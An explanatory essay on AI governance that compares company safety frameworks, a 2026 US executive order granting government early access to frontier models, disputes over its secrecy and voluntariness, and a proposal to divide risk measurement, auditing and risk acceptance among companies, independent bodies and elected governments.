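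Companies now mostly turn measurements into rankings themselves, under their own safety frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 of these frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have closed much of the gap with known methods.

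Companies were weakest in areas that a ranking depends on. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying what they meant. A company without a defined limit can say that one tier is riskier than another, but not whether either is too risky. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards weaken across the industry.

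The assessment covers what companies wrote down, which may differ greatly from what they do. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. Someone who had read only the companies' frameworks would probably have predicted the opposite. OpenAI's framework had a threshold for cyber capability, which OpenAI judged GPT-5.5 had reached, while Anthropic's had no such threshold, as Anterola and colleagues point out.

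President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, giving the US government a larger role. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Under its voluntary framework, the government can have up to 30 days with a powerful new model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. Those partners get early access partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a rejected draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and that some industry officials had wanted 14.

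This sets the order in which people get access, but it doesn't rank risk. The government plans to test the models, but Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the benchmarking as classified. If the results determine who may use a model, outsiders won't be able to check the decision.

Outsiders can't check the rules either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finalised the framework in August but had not published it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect independent testing, because much of the public evidence on these models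 comes from Britain's AISI. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to release key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

Whether the arrangement is really voluntary is disputed. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or approval before release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar view in June, after the government's action against Fable 5 and reports that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies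 at the government's request. The critics have the stronger case in practice. The order doesn't compel anyone, but a company that has just seen the government use export controls against a competitor has a strong reason to cooperate.

An independent body would avoid some of these problems, but it would need powers that no such body has. Anterola and colleagues say that auditors checking a trusted tier's exposure figure would need to know how often identity checks admit the wrong people, users evade monitoring, jailbreaks work and thieves take over accounts, as well as how secure the model's weights are. Companies hold most of this information, and nobody can force them to hand it over for an industry-wide comparison. California's SB-53 fines developers up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own frameworks, but not for failing to meet a common standard, so cautious lawyers have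 a reason to keep those frameworks vague.

The three arrangements can be combined. Companies could supply the measurements, since only they can collect them. An independent body could check the measurements and publish the ranking with its uncertainty. Elected governments could then decide how much risk to accept, since that is a political choice and engineers and auditors have no special authority to make it.
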